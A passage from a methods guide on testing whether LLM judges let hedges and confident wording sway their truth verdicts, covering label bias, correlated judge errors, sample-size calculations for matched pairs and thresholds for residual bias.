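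The developer should also confirm that each rewrite changed how confident the text sounds. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several models score how confident a sentence sounds from 0 to 100, using only its linguistic cues and not their knowledge of the subject. Belem and colleagues found that models struggle to keep that knowledge from affecting how they judge the wording. Before relying on the scores, the developer should therefore check that they are similar for true and false claims that use the same expressions of confidence.

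If a model assigns truth labels to sentences that already contain the cues, its reaction to hedges can bias the labels, and a judge with the same bias will look accurate. Labelling each core claim once, before adding any cue, avoids this. The flip rate can be measured without truth labels.

A majority vote among several models helps less than one might expect because, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) points out, their errors are not independent. The paper models a jury's accuracy with a beta-binomial distribution, which allows for this correlation. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, the distribution gives a correct majority 89.6% of the time when they are independent, but only 81.6% when the correlation between them is 0.5.

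### How many matched pairs

Suppose the flip rate is 20% before a correction and 15% after it, and the developer tests the same pairs both times. Some pairs that used to flip will stop, and some that used to be stable will start. Let *s* be the share that changes in either direction, and δ the fall of 0.05. The number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{s} + 0.84\sqrt{s-\delta^2}\,\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

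The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

| Pairs that stop flipping | Pairs that start flipping | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 8% | 3% | 343 |
| 12% | 7% | 595 |
| 17% | 12% | 909 |

The last row assumes that flips before and after the correction are unrelated. A developer who knows nothing about the overlap should plan for about 900 pairs, but 343 is a reasonable target if a pilot resembles the second row. These numbers apply to one cue and one truth value. Testing boosters and hedges separately on true and false claims requires 343 claims of each kind, or 686 in total. Judging each claim in three wordings, before and after the correction, produces 4,116 verdicts.

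Pairs that reword the same claim are not independent. If each claim appears with five different boosters and the results for the same claim correlate at 0.5, each pair provides a third as much information as an independent one, so the developer needs about 1,030 pairs from 206 claims. The phrases are also a sample, which adds uncertainty. Awuni and colleagues estimated the average effect of assertion at 30.4 points, with an interval from 28.4 to 32.3 when they allowed for the choice of questions. When they also allowed for their choice of three sets of phrasings, the interval ran from 20.7 to 42.0.

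After a correction, the remaining bias can still be large even if the flip rate fell significantly, and it can be real even if it is not statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues set a threshold of five points beyond the changes caused by repeating the prompt. They report a bias if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, no bias if it lies below, and an unclear result otherwise. One of their judges, Solar Decide, had the fewest biases by this rule, but seven of its twelve results were unclear, and it changed about one in ten verdicts when given the same prompt again. A correction should therefore pass only if the whole interval for the remaining effect lies below the threshold.
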